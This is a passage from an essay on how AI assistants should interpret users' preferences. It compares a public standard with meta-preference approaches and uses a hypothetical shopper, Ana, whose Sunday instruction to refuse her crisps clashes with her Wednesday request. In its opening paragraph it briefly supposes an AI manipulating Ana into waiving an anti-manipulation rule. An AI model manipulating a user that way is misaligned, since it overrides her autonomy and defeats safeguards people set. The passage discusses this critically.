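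This settles some questions that meta-preferences leave open. A rule against manipulation would still apply after the AI had persuaded Ana to waive it. The standard is also public, so people can argue about it before anyone builds the system. In Steiner's approach, each person's AI might come to interpret its user in its own way, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a particular AI had gone wrong.

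But it still requires a choice of level. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help. They also allow a simple reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. Ordering for Ana's kitchen is such a task, and her words, choices and brain activity still lead to different orders.

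The standard could include a rule for conflicts between a user's instructions and their past behaviour. People might agree, for example, that a shopping assistant should follow explicit instructions, use past purchases when it has none, and ask when the two clash. The people who set the standard would then be choosing the level, rather than the user or the AI's designer. They would also have to decide whether to infer the public's view of a good assistant from what people say about assistants or from which ones they keep using.

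Ana's wishes could also conflict with the standard. Suppose she tells the AI on Sunday to refuse her crisps for the rest of the week, and on Wednesday she asks for some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over immediate requests, which favours Sunday's instruction. They also say that a good assistant respects autonomy, which might favour Wednesday's request. The AI could remind her of Sunday's instruction and ask whether she has changed her mind, but if she says yes, it has to decide whether to believe her.
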